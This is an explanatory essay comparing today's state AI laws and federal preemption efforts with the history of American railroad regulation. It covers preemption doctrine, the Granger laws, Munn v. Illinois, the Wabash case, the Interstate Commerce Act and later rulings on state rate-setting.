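# State AI laws and federal preemption: what the history of railroad regulation suggests

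## Two industries that states regulated before Congress did

American states began to regulate railroad charges in earnest around 1870. Congress followed in 1887 with the Interstate Commerce Act. The act created the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) and, according to the National Archives' *Interstate Commerce Act (1887)*, made railroads the first industry subject to federal regulation. Over the next few decades, Congress, the courts and the ICC took over most of what the states had been doing. Congress abolished the ICC at the end of 1995.

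AI regulation is at an early stage and may or may not follow the same course as railroad regulation. Since 2024 several states have passed AI laws, a few of them aimed at the companies that build the most powerful models. Congress has not yet passed a general AI law, and the White House has urged it to override the states. Railroad regulation offers a complete history for comparison, from the first state commissions to the end of the federal agency, though scholars still argue about who benefited.

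### How the Constitution divides power over commerce

The Constitution gives Congress power to regulate commerce among the states. The states keep what the Supreme Court calls the police power, a general authority to govern for public health, safety and welfare. These powers overlap a great deal, because almost anything sold in one state comes from another or competes with something that does. When state and federal law conflict, federal law prevails under the Supremacy Clause, which lawyers call preemption. *Federal Preemption* (Adkins, Pepper and Sykes, 2023), a Congressional Research Service primer, divides preemption into express, field and conflict preemption.

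Suppose Ohio requires every electric kettle sold in the state to switch off within 30 seconds of boiling, and Congress then passes a Kettle Act.

If the Act bars state kettle requirements "in addition to, or different than" the federal ones, it expressly preempts Ohio's rule, even if a manufacturer could easily satisfy both. The Supreme Court held that the same phrase in a federal meat-inspection statute preempted extra California rules that slaughterhouses were able to follow. Such a clause does not preempt a state rule that mirrors the federal one, and Ohio could normally let injured buyers sue over a breach of that rule.

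Suppose instead that the Act never mentions the states but creates an agency to license kettle factories and supervise every detail of design. A court may infer that Congress left the states no room to regulate. This is called field preemption, and it displaces even state rules that agree with the federal ones. The Supreme Court has found field preemption in nuclear safety and locomotive equipment. But it is reluctant to do so, and a long and detailed federal scheme is not enough by itself.

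Conflict preemption requires only that two particular rules conflict. If a federal rule required kettles to keep heating for at least 40 seconds after boiling, to kill bacteria, nobody could build a kettle that complied with both that rule and Ohio's, so Ohio's would be preempted. In the Supreme Court's own example, a federal ban on selling avocados with more than 7% oil would preempt a state ban on selling those with less than 8%. The Court does not accept that a company could comply with both rules by withdrawing its product, because then almost no two rules would conflict.

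In a looser version, a company could obey both laws, but the state law gets in the way of what Congress wanted. Suppose federal regulators deliberately let kettle makers choose between timers and steam sensors, to find out which works better. If Ohio requires sensors, a court might strike down its rule as an obstacle. Similarly, in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Court threw out a state-law claim that a car should have had a driver's airbag, because federal regulators had wanted a mix of restraint systems on the road. In *Williamson v. Mazda* (2011), it let a similar claim about seatbelts go ahead because it found that the choice regulators had offered there was not a significant aim of theirs. These cases can depend on how much a judge thinks a federal purpose mattered, which makes them hard to predict. The Court also says that it presumes against preemption in areas the states have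 traditionally governed, but Adkins and colleagues show that it has decided many cases without mentioning the presumption.

Congress also chooses how far a federal rule displaces stricter state rules. Suppose the federal limit is 60 seconds and Ohio's is 30. If the federal limit is a floor, everyone must comply with it, but Ohio may still enforce its stricter limit. If the federal limit is a ceiling, nobody may impose a stricter one, so Ohio's is void.

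Under a moratorium, Congress bars the states from making or enforcing kettle laws for a set period, say ten years, without having to write a kettle rule of its own. Ohio's buyers might then have no shut-off rule for a decade. The AI moratorium that the Senate struck from a budget bill on 1 July 2025 was of this kind, and *State Autonomy in AI Governance* (Hung, 2026) analyses that vote. *When Should Congress Preempt State AI Law?* (Fu and Phillips-Robins, 2025) reviews nuclear power, food labels, car emissions and other cases, and finds that Congress has typically replaced the state laws it removed with a federal rule. It reads the Supreme Court as requiring such a rule. The airline statute of 1978 doesn't quite fit a strict version of that reading, since it barred state rules on rates, routes and services while cutting back federal regulation.

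A savings clause preserves some state law. The Kettle Act might provide that obeying it does not relieve anyone of liability at common law (the law that judges develop case by case), so that a scalded buyer in Ohio can still sue. These clauses can protect less than they seem to. The car-safety statute in *Geier* had one, which helped persuade the Court that the statute did not expressly preempt the lawsuit. The Court still held that the lawsuit was preempted, because it was an obstacle to federal objectives.

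The dormant commerce clause restricts the states even when Congress has passed no law. The clause doesn't appear in the Constitution, but judges infer it from the grant of power over interstate commerce to Congress, as Eule explains in *Dormant Commerce Clause*. If an Ohio law on kettles exempts those made in Ohio, a court will almost certainly strike it down for discriminating against other states' goods. If the law treats all kettles alike, it has a much better chance of surviving, but a court can still weigh its burden on interstate trade against its local benefit. This balancing test comes from the 1970 case *Pike v. Bruce Church*, and Notice & Comment, the blog of the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, calls it the Supreme Court's major test for state laws that don't discriminate.

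The railroad-era doctrine was more categorical. In *Wabash, St. Louis and Pacific Railway Company v. Illinois* (1886), the U.S. Supreme Court accepted that Illinois could regulate the charge for a shipment within the state, such as from Cairo to Chicago. But it held that the state could not regulate any part of the charge for a shipment from Illinois to New York, even though Congress had passed no law on the matter.

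People who want a single national rule often complain of a "patchwork" of state laws that differ on the same subject. Laws can differ without conflicting. If Oregon sets its kettle limit at 45 seconds, a kettle that stops in 30 seconds satisfies both states. If Oregon instead requires 40 seconds of extra boiling, the manufacturer needs a different model for each state.

### Why a shorter trip could cost more

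Much state railroad law responded to complaints about long-haul and short-haul discrimination, the practice of charging more for a short trip than for a longer one over the same line. In *Wabash*, the railroad charged 25 cents per hundred pounds from Gilman, Illinois, to New York. On the same day, it charged 15 cents from Peoria, which was 86 miles farther from New York. A carload of 26,000 pounds therefore cost $65 to ship from Gilman and $39 from Peoria.

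Arthur Hadley's *Railroad Transportation* (1885) explains why a sane business would carry freight at a loss. In his example, a railroad carries 100,000 tons a month at 25 cents a ton. Of the $25,000 it earns, $10,000 pays for running and loading the trains, $5,000 for repairs and general expenses, and $10,000 for interest on the cost of building the line. Only the train expenses fall when traffic falls. A rival then builds a parallel line and gradually cuts the rate to 11 cents. At that rate the old line loses 14 cents on every ton it carries, but it would lose 15 cents on every ton it turned away, because it would still owe the interest and repairs. It therefore keeps carrying freight at any rate above 10 cents. A grocer whose rival sells below cost can stop selling for a while, but a railroad can't. Even bankruptcy doesn't end the competition, because the track remains and the bankrupt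 line can keep running without paying interest.

Kanazawa and Noll (1994), in *The Origins of State Railroad Regulation*, put the same idea as a cost function:

C(q) = F + mq

A railroad carries q shipments, with a fixed cost F for track and terminals and a cost m for each additional shipment. Its average cost per shipment is F/q + m, which falls as traffic grows. Competition drives the price down towards m, which covers none of F.

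Railroads had to recover their fixed costs from some of their customers. Between the big cities, several railroads competed with one another, and with barges on the Great Lakes and the Mississippi when the water was open. Most rural communities had one railroad and no water route, so shippers at small stations paid the fixed costs while those at the junctions got low rates. When railroads tried to escape price wars, they agreed on rates or pooled traffic or earnings, which brought monopoly to the junctions as well.

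Hadley did not think the difference in rates was always gouging. He describes a place on the Delaware coast, which he calls X, where oyster growers could pay at most $1 per hundred pounds to ship to Philadelphia. The railroad put on a special car, but X could fill only half of it. Beyond X was Y, which had plenty of oysters and another route to market that cost $1. Getting oysters from Y to X cost about 25 cents, so the railroad could win Y's business only by charging 75 cents from X onward. It filled half the car at $1 and half at 75 cents for the same service, and the growers at X were furious.

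Suppose half a car holds 10,000 pounds. At $1 per 100 pounds, X's oysters alone bring in $100. A full car brings in $150 if all of it is charged 75 cents, and $175 if X's half is charged $1 and the other half 75 cents. If the car costs $160 to run, the railroad can cover that only by charging unequal rates. The growers at X decided they would rather pay more than lose the car.

It's a good argument, but it doesn't cover everything railroads did. Hadley conceded that it fails for railroads already earning high profits, and that managers often flagrantly exaggerated the differences. A farmer at a station served by one railroad couldn't easily tell which sort of railroad he was dealing with.

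Older remedies had also stopped working. Many charters and land-grant agreements of the 1850s capped railroad charges, but Kanazawa and Noll note that shipping costs then fell so far that the caps no longer had any effect. Farmers could once sue over unjustified rates in their own county courthouse, but from 1863 onwards Congress and the Supreme Court moved nearly all private suits against railroads into federal courts, which were usually farther away and less sympathetic. In the early 1870s, after these remedies had failed, Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which limited railroad and warehouse charges.

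### What frontier AI developers do

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, train the most capable AI models. They run huge amounts of text and other data through many thousands of specialised chips, then sell access to the resulting model for writing software, answering questions and many other tasks. Fu and Phillips-Robins describe an industry with high up-front costs, a fairly low cost of serving each extra customer, and much the same product in every state. Most state AI laws do not regulate frontier development. Fu and Phillips-Robins report that 41 states passed 107 AI laws in 2024, mostly on narrow matters such as sexual imagery and political advertising. The fewer laws aimed at frontier developers respond to a fear that the strongest models could help a non-expert build a weapon of mass destruction or carry out a large cyberattack. Loeb & Loeb's *States Forging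 Ahead With New AI Laws Despite Federal Opposition* (2026) also attributes these laws to an effort to keep pace with security risks. California's SB 53, for instance, requires large developers to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks.

### Three claims about capture

Regulatory capture means steering regulation away from the public's interests and towards those of the regulated industry. Carpenter and Moss (2014), in *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, add that this must happen consistently or repeatedly, and that the industry must bring it about on purpose. They wanted a tight definition because, as Wallach reports in a review of the book, most people who allege capture make no serious attempt to establish cause.

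The idea is most closely associated with the economist George Stigler, who argued in 1971 that industries as a rule acquire the regulation they live under, and that its design and operation mainly benefit them. (Carrigan and Coglianese point out in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"* that he never used the phrase "regulatory capture" in that article.) His thesis conflates claims that can be true independently, such as that the industry wrote the law and that it gained from the law, whoever wrote it. An industry might also do neither and still come to dominate the agency years later.

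Suppose, for example, that the kettle makers fought the Kettle Act and lost, but the cost of a federal licence then drove out small importers and let the remaining firms raise prices. The kettle makers would have gained from a law they did not write. Or suppose the Act hurt them for twenty years, until the public lost interest and every new commissioner came from a kettle company. They would then dominate the agency without having wanted the law or profited from it early on.

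People have made all of these claims about the railroads and the ICC, without always separating them. Kanazawa and Noll describe rival accounts in the research on the 1887 Act. In the oldest, farmers won protection from monopoly. Revisionists replied that the railroads won, because federal regulation helped them keep prices up on competitive long-haul routes. More recent researchers argue that some farmers and the big regional railroads both gained, at the expense of small railroads and of manufacturers who shipped long distances, which would mean that the railroads did not gain or lose as a group.

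### Timeline

Federal officials acted against state AI laws much faster than Congress acted on railroads. President Trump signed an executive order against the AI laws on 11 December 2025, but it contained no comprehensive federal alternative, according to Loyola University Chicago's *Trump's Executive Order Signals Federal Disruption for New State AI Laws*. On 9 January 2026, the Justice Department created an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge such laws in court (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). On 20 March, the White House asked Congress for preemption in a four-page framework, which Just Security's *Beware the AI Preemption Trap* criticises for giving little detail.

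| Railroads | AI |
|---|---|
| 1869: Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners | May 2024: Colorado AI Act |
| 1870: Illinois constitution | September 2024: veto of California's SB 1047 |
| 1871–1874: Granger laws | 1 July 2025: Senate vote on the moratorium |
| 1877: *Munn v. Illinois* | September 2025: California's SB 53 |
| 25 October 1886: *Wabash v. Illinois* | 11 December 2025: executive order on state AI laws |
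| 4 February 1887: Interstate Commerce Act | December 2025: New York's RAISE Act |
| 1906: Hepburn Act | 9 January 2026: AI Litigation Task Force |
| 1914: *Shreveport Rate Cases* | 20 March 2026: National Policy Framework for AI |
| 1920: Transportation Act | |
| 1980: Staggers Rail Act | |
| 1995: ICC Termination Act | |

### What the evidence can show

Statutes and court rulings show who held legal power over railroad rates at a given date, but they are a poor guide to why. Safety law is a useful comparison, because states might have kept control of brakes and crews after losing control of rates. Economists have used county votes and freight rates to work out who wanted regulation and who gained from it, but these data don't measure intentions, so historians also use private letters and the commission's files. The record on AI is far thinner, consisting mostly of recent statutes, executive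 orders, court filings and bills. These can show what each government is trying to do, but very little yet about who will gain.

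## Statutes and rulings: from state railroad laws to a national commission, 1869 to 1887

States tried two different ways of controlling railroads. In 1869 Massachusetts set up a commission to investigate them and publish what it found. Over the next five years Illinois, Minnesota, Iowa and Wisconsin passed the Granger laws, which restricted charges directly. The Supreme Court upheld those laws in 1877, then narrowed their reach in *Wabash* in 1886, a few months before Congress passed its own railroad law.

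### Investigation in Massachusetts, price limits in the Midwest

The Massachusetts Board of Railroad Commissioners could investigate complaints and recommend changes, but it could not set rates. Charles Francis Adams Jr., who led it for many years, focused on honest accounts and voluntary cooperation with the railroads. *Escaping the Periphery* (Maggor 2024) describes him as a harsh critic of the Granger laws.

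If the board found that a railroad was charging a mill town too much to carry coal, it could publish the figures and ask the railroad to charge less. If the railroad refused, the board could take the matter to the legislature, which had reserved the right to revise any fare or freight charge and to repeal a railroad's charter. Railroads therefore had some reason to comply with the board's requests. The board's work was also easier because Massachusetts had no giant railroad monopoly.

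Besides publicity, Adams wanted a state-owned line as a check on the other railroads. He argued for one in an 1873 speech to legislators, *The regulation of all railroads through the state-ownership of one*. But Massachusetts kept to its mild approach for decades. It strengthened the board's powers over rates in 1911, according to the agency history in *Massachusetts. Board of Railroad Commissioners*, an entry in the archival directory SNAC.

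Illinois went much further. An act of 1871 barred railroads from charging as much for a shorter trip as for a longer one. The Illinois Supreme Court struck it down in 1873 because it outlawed every such charge without letting the railroad justify any. That May, the legislature replaced it with an act that made a higher charge for a shorter trip prima facie evidence of unjust discrimination, so the railroad would lose unless it could explain the difference. Charles Lawrence, the chief justice who had written the opinion against the first act, lost his seat in June after farmers campaigned against him. Illinois also gave its railroad commission the power to inspect company books, summon witnesses and issue a schedule of "just and reasonable" rates.

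The other three states set price limits. Minnesota wrote maximum rates into law in 1871 and in 1874 gave the job of setting them to a commission. Iowa's act of 23 March 1874 sorted railroads into Classes A, B and C, with passenger fares capped at 3, 3.5 and 4 cents a mile respectively, according to Federal Cases, a collection of lower-court rulings. Wisconsin's Potter law, passed the same month, limited both fares and freight charges and appointed commissioners.

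The laws took their name from the Grange, a farmers' organisation. For more than 75 years, people credited the Grange with the laws, according to *The Passage and Repeal of Iowa's Granger Law, 1868-1878* (Bailey, 1974). But city merchants were just as active in the campaign, according to *The Granger Laws*.

Most of the price limits didn't last, and only Illinois kept a strong law. Minnesota dropped its system in 1875, Wisconsin repealed the Potter law in 1876 and Iowa repealed its act in 1878. All three then relied on officials who could investigate and advise but had little power over rates, much as in Massachusetts.

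The railroads had fought hard against rate regulation. Alexander Mitchell, president of the Chicago, Milwaukee and St. Paul, told Wisconsin's governor that his directors felt compelled to disregard the legal rates. He also warned that states which meddled with rates would damage their reputation "in money centres" and struggle to raise funds. That warning mattered most to people still waiting for a railroad, and *The Granger Laws* reports that farmers in such areas generally opposed regulation.

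Opponents also said that the laws had stopped railroad construction and wiped out dividends. This claim is hard to accept in full, because a financial panic had hit railroad investment in September 1873, six months before Iowa and Wisconsin acted. Even some supporters had been unsure about the laws. Throne's *The Repeal of the Iowa Granger Law, 1878* quotes the diary of Governor Cyrus Carpenter, who signed Iowa's act but doubted that people would get all the benefit they expected.

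### Munn and Peik let the states regulate

The Supreme Court ruled on the Granger laws on 1 March 1877, in eight cases that the historian George Miller describes as its first ruling specifically on price control. The lead case, *Munn v. Illinois*, was about grain storage. Munn and Scott ran the Northwestern Elevator in Chicago, a warehouse that held grain on its way from railroad cars to ships. An Illinois act of 1871 required them to get a licence and capped their charges at 2 cents a bushel for the first 30 days and half a cent for every 15 days after that. They had been charging 2 cents for the first 20 days and half a cent for every 10 days after that, so storing a bushel for 60 days cost 4 cents at their rates, compared with 3 cents under the act. They ignored the act, and a court fined them $100.

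Munn and Scott argued that the cap deprived them of property without due process of law, which the Fourteenth Amendment forbids. Chief Justice Morrison Waite replied that English and American governments had long capped the charges of ferries, innkeepers and bakers. He reasoned that owners who put their property to a use in which the public has an interest must accept some public control over it. The Chicago elevators clearly met this standard, because nine firms controlled all fourteen of them and agreed on prices every year, and grain from seven or eight western states passed through them on its way east. Waite left it to the legislature to decide whether 2 cents was a fair limit. If legislators abused their power, he wrote, "the people must resort to the polls, not to the courts."

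Justice Stephen Field, dissenting, pointed out that the public has at least as much interest in housing as in grain storage. By Waite's reasoning, he said, a legislature could set the rent of every house in the state. Waite never drew a clear line between a grain elevator and a house. He stressed the elevators' near-monopoly, but he did not say that a business had to be a monopoly before a state could cap its prices.

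Munn and Scott also argued that only Congress could regulate trade between states. Waite answered that their elevator stood entirely in Illinois, so the state could regulate it until Congress acted, even if that indirectly affected trade elsewhere. He added that some other state law might intrude on Congress's power over interstate trade.

The railroads needed a ruling on trains that crossed state lines, and the U.S. Supreme Court gave one in *Peik v. Chicago & Northwestern Railway Company*. Out-of-state bondholders had sued to stop the company from obeying the Potter law. They complained partly about what people would now call a patchwork of state rules. Wisconsin classified freight differently from Illinois, Iowa and Minnesota, and the bondholders said this made it practically impossible to carry freight from Wisconsin to those states. No court checked whether this was true, because Wisconsin's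 officials successfully argued that the case should be dismissed even if every alleged fact was correct.

The Court held that Wisconsin could limit charges on trips within the state. More surprisingly, it held that until Congress legislated, Wisconsin could also limit charges for carrying freight and passengers between Wisconsin and other states. The Potter law did not cover freight passing through the state.

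The bondholders, whose lawyers included Lawrence, the Illinois judge who had lost his seat, also objected that the law took their property. The U.S. Supreme Court's report of *Peik* summarises their argument that cutting a railroad's income by 30% was no different from making it hand 30% to the state treasurer. But Wisconsin's constitution had let the legislature alter or repeal charters since before the company received its own. In 1874, the U.S. Circuit Court had held in the same dispute that investors bought their securities subject to that power.

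### Why Illinois lost the Wabash case

Nine years later the Court abandoned the part of *Peik* that mattered most for long journeys. The case concerned the two carloads bound for New York on the Wabash railroad, one from Gilman at $65 and one from Peoria at $39. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the Peoria load travelled 109 miles within Illinois and the Gilman load only 23. The railroad admitted nearly all of this but argued that each charge paid for a whole trip to New York, which Illinois had no right to regulate.

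The Illinois Supreme Court tried to regulate only the Illinois part of the trip. It presumed, unless the railroad showed otherwise, that each charge was spread evenly over every mile. Suppose New York was 900 miles from the Illinois border:

| Carload from | Total charge | Total miles | Charge for the 23 miles from Gilman to the border |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gilman | $65 | 923 | $1.62 |
| Peoria | $39 | 1,009 | $0.89 |

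Both cars ran over those 23 miles, and the Gilman shippers paid almost twice as much for that stretch. The 900 miles is a guess, but Gilman's rate per mile was at least two-thirds higher than Peoria's however long the rest of the route was.

Justice Samuel Miller, writing for the U.S. Supreme Court majority, agreed that this was obviously discrimination and accepted that Illinois could ban it on trips that began and ended in the state. Illinois lost because he treated the shipment of corn from Illinois to New York as one voyage, including the part inside Illinois, and its price as a price for interstate commerce.

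In practice, Illinois could not help Gilman without changing what somebody paid to reach New York. If the railroad had kept its 25-cent rate from Gilman, it would have had to raise the Peoria rate from 15 cents to more than 25. A Peoria farmer would then have paid more to reach an eastern market because of an Illinois law. (Miller exaggerated this effect. He said that the law would force the railroad to charge the same rate per mile from both places, but its text only required the longer trip to cost more.)

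Miller also worried about what would happen if every state did the same. He relied on a case decided soon after *Munn*, in which the Court had struck down, as a burden on interstate commerce, a Louisiana law that banned racial discrimination on steamboats and other public transport. The Mississippi runs through or beside ten states, and the Court had said that a carrier might face one set of rules on one bank and another on the opposite bank. In *Wabash*, Miller pointed to no state whose rules actually clashed with those of Illinois, but he thought the possibility of a clash was enough.

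*Munn* and *Peik* were awkward for Miller, who had been in the majority in both. He accepted his share of responsibility for their wording. But he said that everyone in 1877 had been preoccupied with whether states could limit charges at all, and that the Court had not fully considered a continuous trip across several states.

Waite, who wrote *Munn*, and Justice Horace Gray joined a dissent by Justice Joseph Bradley. Bradley agreed that Congress could regulate these charges at any time, but argued that a power Congress wasn't using should not stop Illinois from acting. The Court had already let states dam navigable creeks, build bridges over rivers and regulate wharf fees until Congress objected. The Wabash was also an Illinois corporation, and its right to charge customers came from state law.

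### How Congress filled the gap

After *Wabash*, Illinois could not protect the shippers at Gilman, and no federal law protected them either. President Grover Cleveland signed the Interstate Commerce Act on 4 February 1887, less than fifteen weeks after the ruling.

Congress could move this quickly because each chamber had already passed a bill. John Reagan, a Texas Democrat, got the House to pass one as early as 1878. It banned higher charges for shorter hauls, banned pooling (agreements by rival railroads to share traffic or earnings) and left enforcement to the courts. Reagan did not want a commission, partly because he feared that the railroads would control the appointments.

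Shelby Cullom, a Republican senator and former governor of Illinois, preferred a commission with more flexible rules. The Senate passed his bill in 1885 and again in May 1886, after a committee he led had questioned railroad executives, regulators, merchants and farmers around the country. In July the House substituted Reagan's bill. Both chambers had therefore backed federal railroad regulation before the Court decided *Wabash* three months later, though they still had to reconcile their bills. The ruling may have pushed them to settle, and economists have since tried to test whether it did.

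The final Act combined Cullom's commission with Reagan's ban on pooling. These were its main rules for interstate railroad traffic:

- Section 1 required every charge to be reasonable and just, without setting any rates.
- Section 2 barred a railroad from charging one customer more than another for the same service under similar conditions. If two Peoria dealers each paid $39 to send a carload to New York, the railroad could not quietly give one of them $5 back.
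- Section 3 extended this to undue favours for particular places and kinds of freight, as well as particular people.
- Section 4 barred a higher total charge for a shorter trip than for a longer one that included it, on the same line and in the same direction.
- Section 5 banned pooling.
- Section 6 required railroads to publish their rates, stick to them and give ten days' notice of any increase.

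Section 4 seems to cover Gilman's situation, but it applied only under "substantially similar circumstances and conditions", and the Interstate Commerce Commission (ICC) could also grant exceptions. Suppose several railroads competed for Peoria's corn and only one served Gilman. That railroad could argue that conditions at the two places were different, and so charge Gilman more. But differences in competition were the main reason that short trips cost more, so if they counted as different conditions, the rule would hardly ever apply. Congress did not settle whether they counted, and Maggor notes that the phrase became the next legal controversy.

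The ICC had five members, whom the President appointed with the Senate's consent. It could investigate complaints and order a railroad to stop breaking the law, but it had to ask a court to enforce the order. Congress later gave it much stronger powers.

The Act left the states considerable authority. It did not apply to transport wholly within one state, so Illinois could still regulate a trip such as Cairo to Chicago. Section 22, a savings clause, preserved existing remedies under common law and statute. By Maggor's count, 25 of the 38 states had railroad commissions by 1887, and these continued to oversee local rates.

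The Act therefore preempted very little. The Court had used the dormant commerce clause to end state control of interstate charges before any federal rule existed to replace it. Congress then wrote a federal rule for those charges and left other state regulation of railroads in place.

### Rate laws as industrial policy

Maggor reads the western states' rate laws as industrial policy, an attempt by government to steer what an economy produces. Historians have often described the dispute more narrowly, as a fight between farmers and railroads over money. If sending grain a thousand miles east is cheap and moving coal fifty miles to a local factory is expensive, a region will tend to keep growing grain and buy its ploughs from somewhere else. Lower local rates would give local factories a chance to compete.

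States had done this before with canals, which they owned. Maggor describes how Ohio in 1841 raised its toll on New York salt to between two and four times the toll on Ohio salt. Salt imports through Cleveland fell from 109,000 barrels to 36,000 by 1847. Other states retaliated with their own tolls. Miller feared this sort of behaviour if states controlled railroad rates.

The best evidence for Maggor's reading comes from testimony to Cullom's committee. J. M. Joseph, an Iowa farmer, said that his state's railroads carried more coal than grain, and that high local charges on coal and timber hurt Iowans more than the cost of shipping grain. S. J. Loughran, a machinist in Des Moines, complained that eastern manufacturers could ship goods across several states to almost any point in Iowa for less than it cost to ship them between two points within the state. William Dean, a trader in St. Paul,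 even saw a benefit in higher rates to the East, since they might bring industry closer to the grain fields and ranches.

The committee dismissed these arguments in its report and recommended letting railroads charge unequal rates. Congress put Section 4 into the Act anyway, which Maggor considers a western victory.

Alpheus Stickney, a Minnesota railroad man who broke with most of his colleagues, explained how a state could influence long-distance rates without regulating them. Suppose a railroad needs $10,000 a month beyond its running costs, and gets $8,000 of it from local traffic and $2,000 from long-distance traffic. If the state cuts local rates so that local traffic brings in only $6,000, the railroad has to make up the missing $2,000. Stickney thought it should do so by raising its long-distance rates, which he considered too low.

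Long-distance rates were low because railroads competed for that traffic, so a railroad that raised them alone would lose customers. Stickney's plan could work only if competing railroads raised their rates too, and it would be hard to apply where shippers could send goods by boat.

Investors thought the policy would scare off lenders in the East and in Europe. The western states relied on those lenders because they could not afford to build railroads themselves. Some of the complaints were absurd. The Chicago & Alton's annual report, for example, compared life under a railroad commission to slavery.

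Field made a much better version of the argument in an 1886 dissent. A railroad through thinly settled country could take years and many millions of dollars to build, and might earn little until people moved there. He doubted that anyone would pay to build one if the state could set its rates afterwards. Any regulator that needs private companies to build things faces this problem. The risk evidently did not stop railroad investment altogether, since the country's railroad mileage grew by roughly three-quarters in the 1880s while state commissions were spreading. But many of those commissions were weak, so the boom is weak evidence of what strict price limits would have done.

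It is also hard to tell whether the policy worked. Phenomenal World's *Developmental Tracks* (2025), a shorter essay by Maggor, reports that manufacturing jobs in the Midwest rose from roughly 125,000 in 1860 to over 1.1 million in 1900 and more than 2.2 million in 1920. The region's share of American manufacturing jobs rose from 11% to 25%. Maggor gives regulation a good part of the credit. He points to rate regulation and to state requirements that railroads build extra stations, connect with other lines and keep serving small towns at a loss.

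But the Midwest had coal, good farmland and a fast-growing population, and might have industrialised anyway. The dates also fit his argument poorly. Iowa had repealed its price limits in 1878, and Joseph and Loughran were still complaining about local rates several years later. Their testimony explains why some westerners wanted cheap local freight, but Iowa evidently didn't have it yet.

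## Statutes and rulings: how federal power displaced state railroad rates, 1887 to 1995

For ten years after the Interstate Commerce Act, it was unclear whether any government body could set rates for interstate shipments, such as corn sent from Illinois to New York. *Wabash* had barred the states from setting them, and in 1897 the Supreme Court held that Congress had not given that power to the Interstate Commerce Commission either. States could still set rates for trips within their own borders. Congress and the courts did not bring those rates under general federal control until the 1920s, and states kept some authority over them until 1995.

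### The ICC's defeats in 1897

In *ICC v. Cincinnati, New Orleans & Texas Pacific*, the U.S. Supreme Court held that the ICC could find that a railroad had charged too much, but could not set the rate it would charge from then on. For example, if the ICC decided that 25 cents was too much from Gilman to New York and that 18 cents would be fair, it could condemn the 25-cent rate, but the railroad could then charge 24 cents and wait for the next complaint. The ICC had no power to prescribe interstate rates until 1906, as the Court later confirmed.

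The other major ruling, *ICC v. Alabama Midland*, concerned the ban on charging more for a shorter trip than for a longer one, which applied only under "substantially similar" conditions. The Court held that a difference in competition could make conditions dissimilar, which left the ban covering very little.

A dispute over Chattanooga shows the effect. Railroads charged less from the Atlantic coast to Nashville than to Chattanooga, which was nearer. They said they had to match their rivals' rates to Nashville, or the rivals would take the freight and Chattanooga would be no better off. The Court found no unlawful discrimination, according to *The Shreveport Case*, a note in the *St. Louis Law Review*. The railroads' argument is much the same as Hadley's about the oyster growers, and it may well have been right about Nashville, but nearly every railroad serving a junction could make a similar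 one.

Buck's 2025 *Yale Law Journal* article, *Railroad Regulation Reinterpreted*, adds a third defeat from 1897, which weakened the ICC's ability to supervise pools. He interprets the federal railroad laws of the next two decades as Congress's response to these rulings.

### States set rates again, and railroads go to federal court

Several states set railroad rates without waiting for Congress. In 1905 Minnesota's legislature told its railroad commission to obtain a substantial cut in freight rates on general merchandise. After months of public hearings, the commission in September 1906 ordered maximum rates 20% to 25% below what the two largest railroads had been charging. In April 1907 the legislature capped passenger fares at 2 cents a mile and cut carload rates on goods such as grain, coal and lumber. Wisconsin also adopted a 2-cent fare, and North Dakota one of 2.5 cents. Missouri,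 Arkansas, Kentucky and Oregon were soon defending their own rates before the Supreme Court.

By then, railroads had stronger legal grounds for challenging state rates than in the 1870s. In *Munn*, Waite had told owners who thought a price limit unfair to take it up with the voters. The Court began to retreat from this position in 1886, when it said that a state could not make a railroad carry goods without payment. In *Smyth v. Ames* (1898), it struck down Nebraska's freight rates and held that a railroad was entitled to a fair return on the fair value of the property it used for the public.

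Suppose a railroad's property in a state is worth $10 million, and a fifth of its use is for local traffic. If the state's rates leave a profit of $20,000 on that traffic, the railroad earns 1% on that fifth of the property, or $2 million, and a court would probably call the rates confiscatory. The Court later held that the state could not defend such rates by pointing to the railroad's profits on interstate traffic.

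The weak point in this calculation is the $10 million value. A railroad's market price depends on the rates it can charge, so a judge can't use that price to decide whether the rates are too low. The Court admitted that it had no formula and asked for a reasonable judgment based on all the relevant facts, which gave railroads many grounds for dispute.

*Ex parte Young* (1908) gave railroads a way to challenge state rates in federal court before a state could punish anyone. Stockholders sued to stop three railroads from adopting Minnesota's rates and to stop the state's attorney general, Edward Young, from enforcing them. Young replied that the suit was really against Minnesota, and that the Eleventh Amendment generally protects states from private suits in federal court. The Court held that a state's immunity does not protect an official who enforces an unconstitutional law, so a federal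 judge can order him to stop. It also struck down Minnesota's penalties because they were so severe that nobody could safely break the law to test it.

A federal court blocked Minnesota's carload rates in 1907, when the railroads were about to adopt them. The Supreme Court cleared the rates for two of the three companies in 1913, after a six-year delay, but agreed that they were confiscatory for the third, the much smaller Minneapolis & St. Louis.

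### What Congress added in 1906 and 1910

The Hepburn Act of 1906 reversed the *Cincinnati* ruling by letting the ICC set a maximum rate once it had found an interstate rate unreasonable. The Mann-Elkins Act of 1910 addressed *Alabama Midland* by removing the phrase about similar conditions from the short-haul rule, so railroads needed the ICC's permission to charge more for a shorter trip than for a longer one. The act also let the ICC suspend rate increases while it investigated them.

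These laws could displace state rules without mentioning them. For example, the Hepburn Act required railroads to supply transport on reasonable request. In *Chicago, R.I. & Pac. Ry. Co. v. Hardwick Elevator Co.* (1913), the U.S. Supreme Court held that Congress had thereby taken over regulation of the supply of freight cars for interstate shipments and left no room for state rules, which is now called field preemption.

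Congress had exempted transport "wholly within one State" in 1887 and re-enacted the exemption in 1906 and 1910. The railroads now argued that federal law restricted rates within a state anyway.

### Minnesota keeps its rates

The railroads' best evidence came from Moorhead, Minnesota, which faces Fargo, North Dakota, across the Red River. The 248-mile trip from St. Paul to Moorhead on the Northern Pacific cost $7.44 at the railroad's usual 3 cents a mile and $4.96 at Minnesota's 2 cents. A traveller to Fargo could save more than two dollars by buying one ticket to Moorhead and another across the river.

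Travellers worked this out almost immediately. In June 1907 the Northern Pacific sold 4,037 tickets between the Twin Cities and the Minnesota border towns of Moorhead and East Grand Forks, up from 172 a year earlier. Sales between the Twin Cities and the North Dakota towns just across the border fell from 984 to 173. The railroad soon cut its interstate fares to match.

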